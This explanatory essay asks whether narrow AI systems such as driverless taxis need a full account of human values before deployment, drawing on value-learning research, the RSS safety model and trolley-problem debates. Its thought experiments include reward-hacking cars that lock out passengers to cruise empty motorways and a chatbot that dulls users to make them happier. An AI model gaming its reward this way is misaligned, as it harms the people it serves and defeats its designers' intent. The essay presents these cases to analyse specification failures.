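# Whether narrow AI systems can be deployed without understanding the broader consequences of their tasks

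## The question and the two arguments

A narrow AI system does one kind of task in one kind of setting, such as driving a car, scoring patients by how much care they will need, or sorting the posts in a feed. AI safety researchers disagree about how much people must understand before deploying one. Some hold that a good account of the task is enough. Others reply that every task has consequences outside itself, and that judging them requires something close to a complete account of what people value, which nobody has written down.

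Taxi companies now face this question in practice. Nihon Kotsu, a Tokyo taxi firm, wants to open Japan's first commercial driverless service in 2027 with two partners, the ride-hailing company GO and the American driving-software developer Waymo. News On Japan's *Japan Aims to Launch First Fully Driverless Taxis in 2027* reports that the partners have run trials in seven Tokyo wards since April 2025, still with Nihon Kotsu drivers on board, and expect a fleet of around 100 cars. These are "Level 4" vehicles, which can run without a driver under specified conditions. In Las Vegas, Uber customers already ride in driverless cars from Hyundai's subsidiary Motional, as Broderick reported in *Uber, Motional launch fully driverless robotaxi service in Las Vegas* (2026).

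The dispute is about how much a company must know about the consequences of an AI system's task before deploying it. Before a taxi company like Nihon Kotsu removes the drivers from its cars, it certainly needs to know that the software stops for a child who runs into the road. It probably also needs to know how the car behaves when a passenger falls ill, which a human driver would handle without instructions. Perhaps it needs to know how a hundred cars affect traffic outside a station, and how several thousand would later. It would be odd to demand that the company first settle what makes a human life go well.

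It also matters who has the knowledge. The ride-hailing company Bolt has picked Nvidia's Alpamayo software to drive at least 25,000 Lucid cars in Europe, starting with data collection in Madrid in 2027, as Lambert reported in *Lucid's 25,000 Bolt robotaxis will run on Nvidia's self-driving software* (2026). Nvidia can study how the software handles a junction, Lucid can test the brakes, and Bolt can see where the passengers go. None of them is obviously responsible for studying what 25,000 such cars do to European cities. Bostrom and Yudkowsky raise a similar worry about officials in their handbook chapter *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. They write that officials already rely on procedures that spread responsibility until no one can be blamed, and that the verdict of a disinterested machine might protect them from blame even better.

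### Terms

The taxi software is a *narrow system*, an AI system that does one kind of task in one kind of setting because its makers either built it for that or confined it to that. A *general model* can do many unrelated tasks, even if someone deploys it for only one, so a chatbot that an airline uses only to rebook flights is still a general model. Governments use nearly the same idea. The International AI Safety Report 2026 covers "general-purpose AI", which Security Management, in *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks*, explains as models and systems that can do a wide range of tasks in different contexts.

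An *agent* is a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions toward a goal with little human direction. Agents can be narrow or general. A driverless taxi is a narrow agent, while a general model that answers one question and stops is hardly an agent.

A *task specification* consists of the rules, reward or examples that determine what counts as doing the task acceptably. For a taxi, it might include the traffic code, a numerical penalty for hard braking, and recordings of good human driving. It applies within an *operating domain*, which covers the places and conditions in which the system may work and the actions it may take. A *full value specification* would be a far larger statement or learned model of everything people care about, complete enough to judge any outcome. In *What is ambitious value learning?*, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah considers whether a system could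 learn such a specification even with infinite computing power and infinite data. His use of these assumptions suggests that a full value specification is far beyond what a taxi company could obtain.

People who argue about narrow AI often switch between two meanings of "understanding". It can mean that the system understands the consequences of its task, so that it predicts what its actions will lead to and chooses accordingly. It can also mean that the deployer understands them, having studied what the system will bring about before switching it on. A driverless car predicts where a cyclist will be in three seconds but not whether people will stop taking the bus, which somebody at the company or in city hall could look into. So it can be true both that driving software needs no theory of the city's welfare and that a person should think about that welfare before the fleet grows.

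The "broader consequences" come in three kinds, and they call for different remedies:

- An *omitted harm* occurs inside the operating domain, where the task specification failed to rule it out. A house-sitter with instructions to water every plant daily drowns the cactus.
- An *aggregate effect* comes from many acceptable runs, or many copies, taken together. One person who cuts across a lawn leaves no mark, and a few hundred wear a path.
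- An *off-task effect* falls outside the task, and the system can cause it because its abilities or its access reach further than the task does. A cleaner who looks after the office kitchen, but holds a key to every room, can read the director's files.

A driverless taxi that stops legally but lets a passenger out beside an unlit ditch causes an omitted harm. Thousands of taxis circling empty between fares produce an aggregate effect, even if each one obeys every rule. Off-task effects are harder to imagine for software that controls only steering, speed, signals and doors, and the case for narrow systems starts from this point.

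### Why the task might be enough

One argument holds that narrow systems need no full value specification because their abilities and uses are limited. Software that drives a taxi cannot empty a bank account or talk someone into a fraud, however badly it performs, because it has neither the ability nor access to the tools it would need. It also operates only on certain streets and in certain weather. The company deploying it can therefore go through the ways it might do harm, which would be hopeless for a system that could do whatever a person at a computer can do.

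Next, someone has to be able to state what behaviour is acceptable within those limits, or at least show it by example. Engineers of driving software have tried to state it in formal rules. The literature on showing it by example is larger, and takes much of its vocabulary from *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, a 2015 Arbital post by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano.

Christiano imagines building an AI that learns what he wants and helps him get it, and describes two extreme versions of this aim. In the ambitious version, the AI learns his preferences about the very long run. It could carry on with his goals after his death, and if humanity disappeared it could rebuild the kind of civilisation people would have wanted. In the narrow version, it learns what he is trying to do at present, such as make an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone or fix a bug without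 introducing another. The narrow learner may correct mistakes he would recognise as mistakes, but it does not replace his short-term plans with wildly different ones on the theory that these would serve his deeper values better.

He considers the ambitious version very hard, and doubts that "what I want" always refers to a single thing. People give inconsistent answers to simple questions, such as how to weigh their own welfare against other people's, and a complete account would also have to cover population ethics and technologies that do not exist yet. The narrow version requires less. Where a person's preferences are muddled, it is enough for the machine to do at least as well as a human would and to make only the improvements that humans would reliably recognize. For example, taxi software can learn that a passenger wants to reach the station in comfort and without hurting anyone, even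 if it has no view on population ethics.

Christiano did not think this solved the larger problem. A clever enough machine could make much better long-term plans than humans can, and people will eventually want to use those plans. Correcting recognisable errors will then no longer be enough. These doubts apply much more to superintelligent planners than to taxis. He still expected narrow learning to go further than his colleagues assumed. A machine could learn robust intermediate goals, such as keeping its users in effective control of it. It could help people deliberate with fewer errors and leave the conclusions to them. Or it could help with one short-term aim after another until its users could carry out sophisticated plans of their own. He offered all this as informal argument, and he wrote that the relationship between narrow learning and the control of very capable systems was still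 poorly understood.

Shah, who later included the post in a series on value learning, defines *narrow value learning* as producing the behaviour people want in some narrow domain, with no expectation that the behaviour will carry over to novel circumstances. The simplest method is imitation, which limits the machine to its teacher's level. A machine can also learn from people's judgements of its behaviour and surpass them, because people can often tell whether something was done well even if they couldn't do it themselves. Narrowness on this definition comes in degrees. A program that learns which food someone likes is much narrower than one that learns a person's life goals and helps to achieve them. If the domain is every possible input, the result looks much like ambitious value learning.

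Christiano talks about the aims a machine learns, while Shah talks about the behaviour it shows. Shah thought the two refer to the same thing. In practice, any assurance the domain version gives a deployer holds only inside the domain, so somebody has to know where the domain ends and notice when the system has left it.

The mathematics behind learning from judgements shows what the narrow setting buys. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, set out the usual model of a person choosing among options, which goes by the name of Boltzmann rationality:

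$$P(c) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U(c)]\right)$$

Here $P(c)$ is the probability that the person picks option $c$, and $\mathbb{E}[U(c)]$ is the value they can expect from it. The number $\beta$ measures how reliably they pick the best option. At $\beta = 0$ they choose at random, and as $\beta$ grows they come closer to always choosing the best. If the expected values of two routes to the station differ by 1, the person takes the better route about 73 per cent of the time with $\beta = 1$ and about 95 per cent with $\beta = 3$. A learning program observes the person's choices and uses the formula to estimate the $U$ that would make them likely.

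$U$ is a single number, so the method assumes that people can trade everything at stake against everything else. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this is false of human values in general, but they accept it for narrow decisions without sharp practical or moral dilemmas. People buying groceries weigh quality against cost, for example, and people planning a trip weigh time against comfort. If the program gets $U$ somewhat wrong in such a setting, the outcome may still be bad, but they argue that a bounded system "will not reliably bring about unintended non-local effects". They also warn that a reward learned in one context is unlikely to work in another, and that adding contexts one by one amounts to solving many narrow problems and combining the answers.

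This is probably the most careful modern statement of the case for narrow systems. Its argument is conceptual and uses no deployment data. It covers only what a single system pursues and doesn't address the combined effects of ten thousand well-behaved copies.

The argument relies on ordinary institutions to handle the broader consequences. Cars changed where people live and lifts changed how high they build, but nobody required the engineers to have a theory of value first. Courts, insurers, planners and safety regulators dealt with the results, though not always well. If driverless taxis clog the streets, a city can charge them for it. Bostrom and Yudkowsky accept much of this. They write that building a robot arm that avoids crushing people is no more morally fraught than building a flame-retardant sofa, and that it poses new programming problems but no new ethical ones.

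They make an exception, though, for work with a social dimension. Software that takes over a judgement people used to make must meet the same demands as the people did, including that someone can inspect the decision, predict it and answer for it. Their example is a bank that uses machine learning to recommend mortgage applications for approval. The bank deliberately hides each applicant's race from the algorithm, but the approval rate for black applicants still falls. In a test with ten equally qualified applicants, the algorithm accepts the white ones and rejects the black ones. The cause may be something like applicants' past addresses in poor areas, and if the algorithm is a complicated neural network, an auditor might never find it. The system is narrow, yet it produces an omitted harm within its own task.

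### When a narrow aim goes stale

A reader who commented on Christiano's post argued that the subgoals a narrow system learns make sense only while circumstances stay the same. People want dollars because dollars buy things, and would stop wanting them if they became worthless. How would a machine that had learned to acquire dollars, but not what they were for, detect that the goal no longer served a purpose?

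Shah answered that by default it wouldn't. Someone has to actively keep such a system in line with what people want, and he knew of no literature on how to do this. The reader asked whether the user must foresee a collapse in the dollar, realise that the machine might sell all their other possessions for dollars, and supply new training data beforehand. Shah hoped not. He thought the system might be able to detect when it needed more guidance, and keep options open wherever it was unsure. He also saw the danger as a slow drift in people's priorities that causes mounting errors if no one corrects for it, rather than a sudden change that makes pursuing yesterday's aim catastrophic.

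The reader doubted that keeping options open was so simple to learn. Which options are worth keeping depends on what a person ultimately wants, and a narrow learner is assumed to have no model of that. Shah partly conceded this. He expected a capable system to pick up a rough idea of people's ultimate values along the way, for instance that they do not want to die, without being able to turn it into a quantity to maximise. He called most of this speculation. If he is right, a narrow learner that stays useful through large changes already has a partial model of broader values, and narrow and ambitious learning differ less than they seemed to.

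The problem is worst for systems that run for a long time with no one checking them. When a street floods or the city reroutes its ambulances, a taxi company can use a cruder remedy and remove the area from its fleet's operating domain until its engineers have adapted the system. This works as long as someone notices the change, so it depends on the deployer's understanding rather than the system's.

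### Why the task might not be enough

Bostrom and Yudkowsky begin the opposing argument with a toaster. Its designer pictures a slice of bread and what the heating element will do to it. The purpose of making toast exists only in the designer's mind. If someone puts a cloth in the slot, it may catch fire, because the design is now operating in a context that nobody pictured. Engineers make nuclear reactors safe by the same method on a larger scale, and there too people have all of the understanding. They imagine valves failing and cores overheating, and design the reactor so that none of these failures ends in catastrophe.

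Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, already departs from this pattern. Its programmers could not store a good move for every position because there are far too many positions, and a machine that only repeated their own choices would have played no better than they did. So they gave up the ability to predict its moves, but they had justified confidence that the moves led toward positions that count as won under the rules of chess. A *local* specification describes the behaviour itself, but Deep Blue's was *non-local* because it described the distant results that the behaviour should bring about.

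Nobody had to worry about the broader consequences of Deep Blue's moves, because the rules of chess completely define a good outcome and the moves changed only the position on the board. Driving gives more reason for concern, because no set of rules fully defines a good journey and the car shares the street with people who did not choose to use it.

A general system, by contrast, would act across thousands of contexts, including some that no human has yet met. Bostrom and Yudkowsky compare its behaviour to the ways people feed themselves, which include millions of different activities and fit no short description. For such a system, they write, "there may be no local specification of good behavior". Its designers would have to require that it do only things whose consequences do not harm humans. Because the deployer's foresight no longer suffices, they can build in that requirement only if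 the system itself works out the consequences of its actions, which a toaster cannot do. Inspectors would have to verify what the system is trying to do, since they could no longer verify its behaviour in every setting. Bostrom and Yudkowsky admit that this is an uncomfortable position, like that of an engineer who assures everyone that his aeroplane's design is very safe but has no idea whether it will flap its wings or fill itself with helium.

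They do not aim this argument at single-purpose systems. They say the safety problems of AI within one domain are "relatively easy to envisage" and call the general case a qualitatively different class of problem. The two sides therefore hardly disagree about the systems of that time. The opposing argument applies to narrow deployments in which a general model does a narrow job. Deep Blue played only chess because it could do nothing else, not even play draughts. A general model that books appointments can still do other things, but its training, its instructions and the permissions set by its deployer keep it to that job. The main question the two sides now have to settle is whether such a deployment should be classed with Deep Blue or with general systems, though some researchers have looked for designs in between, such as agents with limits on their effort or reach.

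Yudkowsky had already made a more radical claim in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". He imagines an Outcome Pump, a device that resets time until a specified outcome occurs. Its owner's mother is trapped in a burning building. The owner cannot enter his request in English, so he sets the device to favour outcomes in which she is further from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. Had he added a clause against explosions, she might have fallen from a second-storey window and broken her neck. Each added clause still leaves other ways for her to leave the building, and he cannot know beforehand which of his values he will need to tell the good ways from the terrible ones.

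Yudkowsky's conclusion does not hold for every machine, and he exempts genies that "aren't very powerful or intelligent". If it did, it would defeat the case for narrow systems, because getting one person out of one building is about as narrow as a task can be. The danger in the story comes from a device that can reach any physically possible outcome, however strange, whereas taxi software chooses among a few manoeuvres.

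Language models have since prompted a further reply. A model trained on trillions of words about what people want already contains much information about human values, so perhaps a short instruction in plain English can draw on it, and nobody has to spell out the clause about the gas main. In a note he added in May 2024, Yudkowsky denied that the story was ever about what a machine could predict or understand. He meant it to show the complexity of what a superintelligence would have to *want*. A model might correctly predict that the owner would hate the explosion and still choose it. This complicates the reading on which the system does the understanding, because testing whether a system can predict a consequence does not show a deployer whether it will act on that prediction.

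### What would count as evidence

A crash alone is weak evidence for or against either argument. If a driverless taxi runs a red light, the specification was fine and the software failed to meet it, so the remedy is better engineering. The informative cases are those where a system met its specification and still hurt someone, or did something the specification didn't cover.

The significance of an omitted harm depends on what happens when engineers try to fix it. If they add a rule after each incident, the rule holds, and incidents become rarer, then people can state acceptable behaviour in that domain well enough, though perhaps not at the first attempt. If each rule leads to a new and stranger failure, the domain resembles the burning building, and the case for using narrow systems there is weaker.

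Aggregate effects are evidence of whether narrow deployment can rely on institutions. The case for narrow deployment is stronger if outsiders noticed an effect while it was still small and had the power to act on it, and weaker if the effect took years to come to light or only the company had the data that would have shown it. A lack of reported effects is weak evidence that there were none if nobody was measuring them.

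Evidence about off-task effects has to come mostly from general models, because systems like Deep Blue pass this test only by being unable to act outside their task. Researchers can train a model for one job and check whether its behaviour elsewhere stays the same. They can also give an agent a bounded task and check whether it stays within those bounds when a shortcut lies outside them.

It also matters what would have prevented a given harm. Perhaps only a system with a good model of human values and a disposition to act on it could have prevented some harms, and these would support the opposing argument in full. The deployer would have discovered others in a few weeks of study. Those harms show that somebody needed to understand the consequences, but not necessarily the AI system. The bank in the mortgage story could have found its problem by counting approvals by race, even if the count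 would not have shown the cause.

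## A safety rule for driving that needs no theory of values

Traffic law has detailed rules for signs, lanes and speeds, but it leaves the hard part to a general duty to take reasonable care. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), by three researchers at Mobileye, Intel's driver-assistance division, tries to define that duty mathematically. It proposes a task specification called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which refers to positions, speeds and rights of way but contains no account of what people value.

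They wanted a rule because they did not think test driving could supply enough evidence. Human drivers in the United States have roughly one fatal accident per million hours, so at 30 miles an hour a company would have to drive 30 million miles to show that its software is as safe. The three authors thought the public would accept only machines a thousand times safer, which raises the figure to 30 billion miles, and every change to the planning code would restart the count. Tsui (2026) reports in *ML at Waymo* that Waymo's cars had driven more than 170 million miles with no human driver by the end of 2025. That is well past the first figure but less than one per cent of the second.

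RSS does not promise that a car will never be in a crash. When a car has neighbours on every side on a motorway, nothing it does can stop one of them from swerving into it. The aim is that the car never causes a crash and makes up for reasonable mistakes by others. It has to follow five rules:

1. Do not hit the car in front.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Do not insist on right of way. A green light does not entitle a car to hit another that is stuck in the junction.
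4. Take care where something blocks the view.
5. Avoid any crash that you can avoid without causing another.

### Keeping a safe distance

The first rule shows how the mathematics works. Suppose one car follows another along a single lane. In the worst case the front car suddenly brakes hard, and the rear car keeps accelerating for a moment before it reacts. The smallest gap that still prevents a collision is

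$$d_{\min} = \max\left( v_r t + \frac{a t^2}{2} + \frac{(v_r + a t)^2}{2 b_{\text{weak}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2 b_{\text{strong}}},\; 0 \right)$$

- $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
- $t$ is the rear car's response time.
- $a$ is the most the rear car may accelerate during that time.
- $b_{\text{weak}}$ is the weakest braking the rear car may apply afterwards.
- $b_{\text{strong}}$ is the strongest braking the rear car has to expect from the front car.
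- Taking the maximum with 0 means that a negative result counts as zero.

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, and the third gives its braking distance. The last term, which is subtracted, is the distance the front car covers while stopping. If both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 3 m/s², weakest braking of 4 m/s² and strongest braking of 8 m/s², the terms are 10, 0.375, 57.78 and 25 metres. The gap must then be at least 43.16 metres, or a little over two seconds of driving at that speed.

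The proof that this prevents rear-end collisions is by induction. Two cars cannot collide until the gap between them falls below the minimum. At that moment, by the definition of the minimum, the rear car still has room to stop if it limits its acceleration during the response time and then brakes at the required rate. It therefore either regains a safe gap or stops without touching the car in front, and the same argument applies from there. A car can work out its duty toward each neighbour separately and obey the strictest one. The paper extends this reasoning to lane changes, junctions, pedestrians and blocked views, and proves that there would be no collisions if everyone on the road followed the rules.

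*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a proof of part of the model, for cars moving along a lane, in a theorem prover, a program that checks each step mechanically. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model* applies the rules to 37 types of situation that precede about 99.4 per cent of American light-vehicle crashes. Both results are theoretical and assume that the car has detected the other vehicle, which in practice depends on its sensors.

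The proof also depends on the numbers assumed. If the front car brakes harder than $b_{\text{strong}}$, there may be a crash. A regulator could set that number very high, but the cars would then drive very cautiously. In the example, assuming that the front car might stop instantly would raise the minimum gap from 43 to 68 metres. If instead the rear car could be relied on to brake at 6 m/s² rather than 4, the gap would shrink from 43 to 24 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose these values.

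So RSS contains a small judgement about values. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) interprets RSS as a permission to drive assertively and an obligation not to drive aggressively, and calls the line between them social because it depends on what a particular society accepts. Whoever sets the numbers in RSS has to trade risk against the flow of traffic. Governments already do this when they set speed limits, without agreeing on what makes a life go well.

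RSS assigns blame in a similar way. Once a situation has become dangerous, each road user must respond in a prescribed way, and anyone who doesn't is responsible for the crash that follows. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian who waits at a red light while a car approaches on green. The car may assume that she will stay on the pavement. If she steps out while the car can still stop, it must brake, even though it has priority. If she steps out too late for the car to stop and it hits her, it is not responsible. They conclude that the car can drive at normal speed "without worrying about the pedestrian".

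Many human drivers would slow down if the pedestrian were a small child or visibly drunk. A car that did not slow down could follow the rule exactly and still kill someone, which would be an omitted harm. Engineers who thought of this problem could probably fix it by assuming more erratic movement from children, since RSS already allows different settings for different road users, but someone would have to think of it first.

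### Cars that lock out their passengers

RSS limits what a car may do, but something else has to make it go anywhere. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2020), in *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner*, consider a car that learns by trial and error to maximise a reward:

$$R = c_s R_s + c_u R_u + c_c R_c$$

The safety term $R_s$ is −1 if there is an accident and 0 otherwise. The usefulness term $R_u$ is minus the average amount by which the car drives below the legal speed. The comfort term $R_c$ is minus the average jerk, which is the rate at which acceleration changes. The weights $c_s$, $c_u$ and $c_c$ set how much each term counts.

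None of these terms can rise above zero. A taxi that stands at kerbs and red lights for a tenth of its time, on streets with a limit of 15 metres per second, scores −1.5 or worse for usefulness. An empty car that cruises on a motorway at exactly the limit loses almost nothing. In the thought experiment, millions of cars keep learning on real roads until they find this solution. One day they all stop, the confused passengers get out, and the cars lock their doors and drive to the motorway. The designers had asked for safety, usefulness and comfort, but forgot to specify that people should be able to use the service.

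RSS would not have prevented this, because empty cars that keep their distance on a motorway break none of its five rules. The designers could add a reward term for passengers carried, but the authors expect a strong enough optimiser to find another gap, as happened with each new clause in Yudkowsky's story of the burning building. They therefore restrict where the learning happens instead of trying to write a complete reward.

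Their restriction depends on a distinction between two kinds of misalignment. In *strategic* misalignment, the learner changes the world while it is still optimising its reward, as the cars did when they got rid of their passengers. In *agnostic* misalignment, the learning doesn't change the world, and the harm comes later from the use of the finished system. Their example is Netflix, whose recommendation system learned from data about what viewers liked, with binge viewing appearing only after the system's launch. They compare this to the methane from cows and the carbon dioxide from engines. They argue that if such effects counted as misalignment, every technology would be misaligned and the word would be useless.

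To keep a learner from being strategic, its designers train it in a "buffered environment", in practice a simulator. A hypothetical verifier labels each simulated run as acceptable or not. A learner counts as non-strategic if it trained in the simulator and the policy it produced is acceptable in all but a small fraction $\delta$ of simulated runs.

By the first theorem, learning from a fixed set of data is always non-strategic. A program that learns to label photographs changes the labels it gives but has no effect on which photographs it receives. The verifier checks only the photographs and their correct labels, so if the data are acceptable, every program trained on them passes, whether good or bad.

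This result is weaker than it sounds, because the bank's mortgage software in Bostrom and Yudkowsky's example would also pass. That software learned from past applications and did not affect who applied. The proof works because the verifier never sees the program's decisions. If it could see which applicants the software turned down, it could fail the software. The paper acknowledges that a non-strategic system may still cause a catastrophe, so its term "safe" means only that the learner did not manipulate the world to raise its score.

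The second theorem is more useful to a company that wants to deploy something. It covers trial-and-error learning in a simulator, and it assumes that a person who watches a simulated run can tell whether it is acceptable. Suppose that more than a fraction $\delta$ of a policy's runs are bad. The chance that $m$ randomly chosen runs all look fine is then at most $(1-\delta)^m$, which is no more than $e^{-\delta m}$. To push this chance down to $\nu$, the person has to watch and approve

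$$m \geq \frac{\ln(1/\nu)}{\delta}$$

runs. For 95 per cent confidence ($\nu = 0.05$) and a failure rate of 0.1 per cent ($\delta = 0.001$), this gives $\ln 20 / 0.001$, or about 3,000 runs. If each lasts ten minutes, that is 500 hours of viewing, which a small team could do in a few weeks. They would have to repeat it for each new version of the policy.

However, a failure rate of 0.1 per cent is high for a taxi fleet, because it would allow 100 bad rides a day in a fleet that gives 100,000. People would have to watch about three billion runs to confirm that the cars meet the one-in-a-billion standard that the same authors set in 2017. The method would easily catch cars that lock out their passengers, because the fault would appear in nearly every run. But it could not rule out a rare fatal crash, and a rule backed by a proof, such as RSS, is much better suited to that.

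### Whether a person can recognise a bad run

The theorem applies to real streets only if the simulator resembles them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues themselves gave a good reason in 2017 to doubt that it would. A simulator might predict the accident rate of one driving policy almost perfectly, but fail when engineers change the policy. If the new version very occasionally makes an odd manoeuvre that confuses human drivers, a simulator that doesn't model their confusion will miss the resulting crashes. They concluded that validating a simulator is as hard as validating the driving policy itself.

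The definition is also a problem because it depends on what someone decided to simulate. Harm that appears only outside the simulator counts as agnostic, so the less a simulator contains, the more kinds of harm fall into that category. If it modelled cars and roads but no passengers, the empty cars on the motorway would look acceptable. The engineers could then call the locked doors a butterfly effect, although they were the paper's main example of strategic misalignment.

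The weakest assumption is probably that a person can recognise a bad run. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this with the example of a chatbot trained to make people happy, which learns that less intelligent people are happier and slowly makes its users less intelligent. Nothing in the simulator measures intelligence, so a person reading the conversations sees only cheerful users. They call this "the matrix problem", after the film, and leave it to future work. They expect that people can show the assumption to hold only in narrowly defined applications.

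Driving is a good candidate for such a rule because almost anyone can recognise a collision or a passenger hammering on a locked door. But a reviewer judges one run at a time, and some harms are visible only across many. If cars braked slightly later for people in wheelchairs, each run might look fine, and only someone who compared thousands would notice. The same holds for taxis that circle empty between fares. A reviewer who approved all 3,000 runs would still know very little about how a whole fleet affects a city.

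The authors discuss the loss of driving jobs more directly than any other aggregate effect. They imagine that millions of robotic cars perform exactly as designed, professional drivers lose their jobs, and social unrest follows. They write, "Clearly, this is not an AI issue", and call it a butterfly effect of automation.

They have a point that the remedy lies outside the car's design. Changing the reward for smooth braking won't help an unemployed taxi driver, but retraining, taxes or a slower rollout might. If engineers had to solve unemployment before releasing a self-driving car, they would never release one. But drivers losing their jobs is too easy to predict to count as a butterfly effect. In their own 2017 paper, they say that the business depends on providing transport more cheaply without a driver than with one, so saving the driver's wage is much of the reason to build the system.

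The classification concerns only whether the learning algorithm has a defect, so the company may still need to consider the drivers before deployment. The company and the city could do this with ordinary labour statistics, and a theory of human values would add little.

### Trolley problems

Another objection is that driving software needs a theory of values for emergencies, because it must decide whom to save when it cannot save everyone. Philosophers call these cases trolley problems, after a story in which the driver of a runaway trolley can steer it away from five workmen and onto a track where it will kill one. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) put such choices to the public on a website. In each scenario, a driverless car could stay on course or swerve, with different victims either way, and visitors chose the outcome they preferred. The site collected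 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

The scenarios varied nine factors, including the victims' age, sex, fitness and social status. Participants most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. A young character's chance of survival was 49 percentage points higher than an old one's. The preference for the young was much weaker in a group of mostly Asian and Islamic countries that included Japan and Indonesia. It also conflicts with the rules that a German government commission proposed in 2017, which prohibit any distinction by age. The participants chose to visit the site, so the figures may not represent their countries.

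If cars had to follow such preferences, a task specification for driving would need to include a ranking of human lives, and people disagree about that ranking. Awad and colleagues argue that society has to agree on the rules beforehand, however rarely the dilemmas occur.

Several philosophers reply that a car will hardly ever be able to choose between victims. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, reports Johannes Himmelreich's argument that a car moving slowly enough to choose can usually avoid the dilemma, while a car moving too fast to avoid it probably lacks the control to choose. Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, concludes that braking in a straight line is always less risky than swerving, given how tyres grip the road and how little the car would know about the outcome. Lawlor (2021), in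 *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, argues for a similar rule on moral grounds, that a car should not swerve unless it can do so without putting others at risk.

The industry seems to agree. *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (2023) cites a review of manufacturers' reports that found no mention of trolley problems, though several companies discussed ethically difficult "edge cases". One of them, Nuro, builds delivery vehicles with no one inside and says these vehicles can put the safety of people ahead of the cargo in an unavoidable collision.

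Gibea and Uszkai (2026), in *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles*, write that the overwhelming majority of situations driverless cars face are "mundane". They repeat Himmelreich's examples of approaching a crossing with limited visibility and turning left across oncoming traffic. *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) describes these as a balance between safety, the law and efficient traffic. A regulator strikes a similar balance when setting the braking values in RSS.

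Keeling argues that trolley problems are useful even if they never occur on real roads. He compares them to the ideal gas law, which helps to explain how real gases behave even though no real gas is ideal. In the same way, artificial cases can reveal which features of an action matter morally. Suppose a motorcyclist is skidding toward a crowd. A driverless car could brake and let him hit the crowd, or accelerate into him and save them. If the only aim were to minimise harm, the car would have to kill the motorcyclist, and Keeling thinks this is too demanding. He also rejects the claim that real driving is different because it involves probabilities, since a car that weighs uncertain outcomes still needs some measure of how bad each outcome would be.

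He is right that driving software cannot be morally neutral. RSS in effect already contains a moral position on his example, because its fifth rule requires a car to avoid a crash only if it can do so without causing another. Its treatment of the pedestrian at the red light is not neutral either. Awad and colleagues found that people in poorer countries with weaker institutions are more tolerant of those who cross illegally, so people there might find the rule harsh. But a legislature could debate and write down these few positions, and a car does not need a complete theory of ethics to follow them.

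The public may still want an answer about the dramatic cases. In *Ethical dilemmas are really important to potential adopters of autonomous vehicles*, 1,006 people divided 100 points among ten challenges facing driverless cars. They gave the most to ethical dilemmas, an average of about 14 points, compared with 10 under an equal split. This gives companies a reason to explain what their cars will do in an emergency, but it doesn't show that such emergencies are common.

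### General models inside the car

The argument so far has assumed driving software that can only drive, but developers have begun to build it from general models. Waymo (2024) presented EMMA, a research model that used Google's general model Gemini to plan a car's path directly from sensor data. In *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, a talk on the same line of work, Vanhoucke gives an example of a model working out from a picture whether a car may park in a spot on a Wednesday at 4pm.

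By the end of 2025, Waymo was describing a general model as part of its main system. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one component that combines camera, lidar and radar data for fast reactions, and another that is a vision-language model, which processes images and text together. Waymo trained this model using Gemini and fine-tuned it on driving so that it could use Gemini's knowledge of the world in rare situations. For example, if a vehicle ahead is on fire but the lane beside it is clear, the model can recognise the danger and prompt the car to turn around or take another route.

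These models are too large to run in a car, so Waymo uses them to train smaller models that reproduce their behaviour and do the driving. Separate onboard software checks every path that the smaller models propose. RSS could serve as such a check, because its rules apply to a car's movements however the software arrives at them, though Waymo does not say that it uses RSS.

Waymo's training partly meets the condition that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues set in 2020. Its driving model learns by trial and error only in simulation. Waymo also uses experience from real streets in training, but it tests each new version in the simulator before releasing it. However, another AI system, the Critic, does most of the judging by automatically flagging poor driving. The driver, the simulator and the Critic all come from the same underlying model, so they could share a blind spot that an independent human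 reviewer would notice.

The simulator has also become more general. Waymo (2026) built a new one on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates many kinds of interactive 3D environments. It can produce scenes that test drivers almost never meet, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. This helps with the worry that engineers will forget to simulate something, but it does not show that simulated people react as real people would, which was the 2017 objection.

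General knowledge does not always lead to better driving. Ling, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BLUE*, found that for models that can produce both language and driving actions, using language mattered on only a small fraction of test routes, where it could greatly improve the driving or make it much worse. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Language-Action Understanding and Generation for Autonomous Driving*, report a persistent mismatch between existing models' instructions and their actions. According to *Learning Vision-Language-Action World Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026), such models often go straight from observation to action without modelling how the scene will develop. A model may therefore contain a lot of information about streets and people but make little use of it to predict the consequences of a turn. These findings come from research models and may not hold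 for Waymo's cars on the road.

Whether such software is still narrow depends on how much of its other abilities it has kept. In September 2026, the Qwen team and Huazhong University of Science and Technology released a driving model trained on general material as well as driving data. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026) reports that the model largely kept its general abilities with images and language, so it is a general model even when it is used only for driving. The small models in Waymo's cars are harder to classify. They were trained only to drive, but by a teacher model with broad knowledge, and Waymo has not reported what else they can do.

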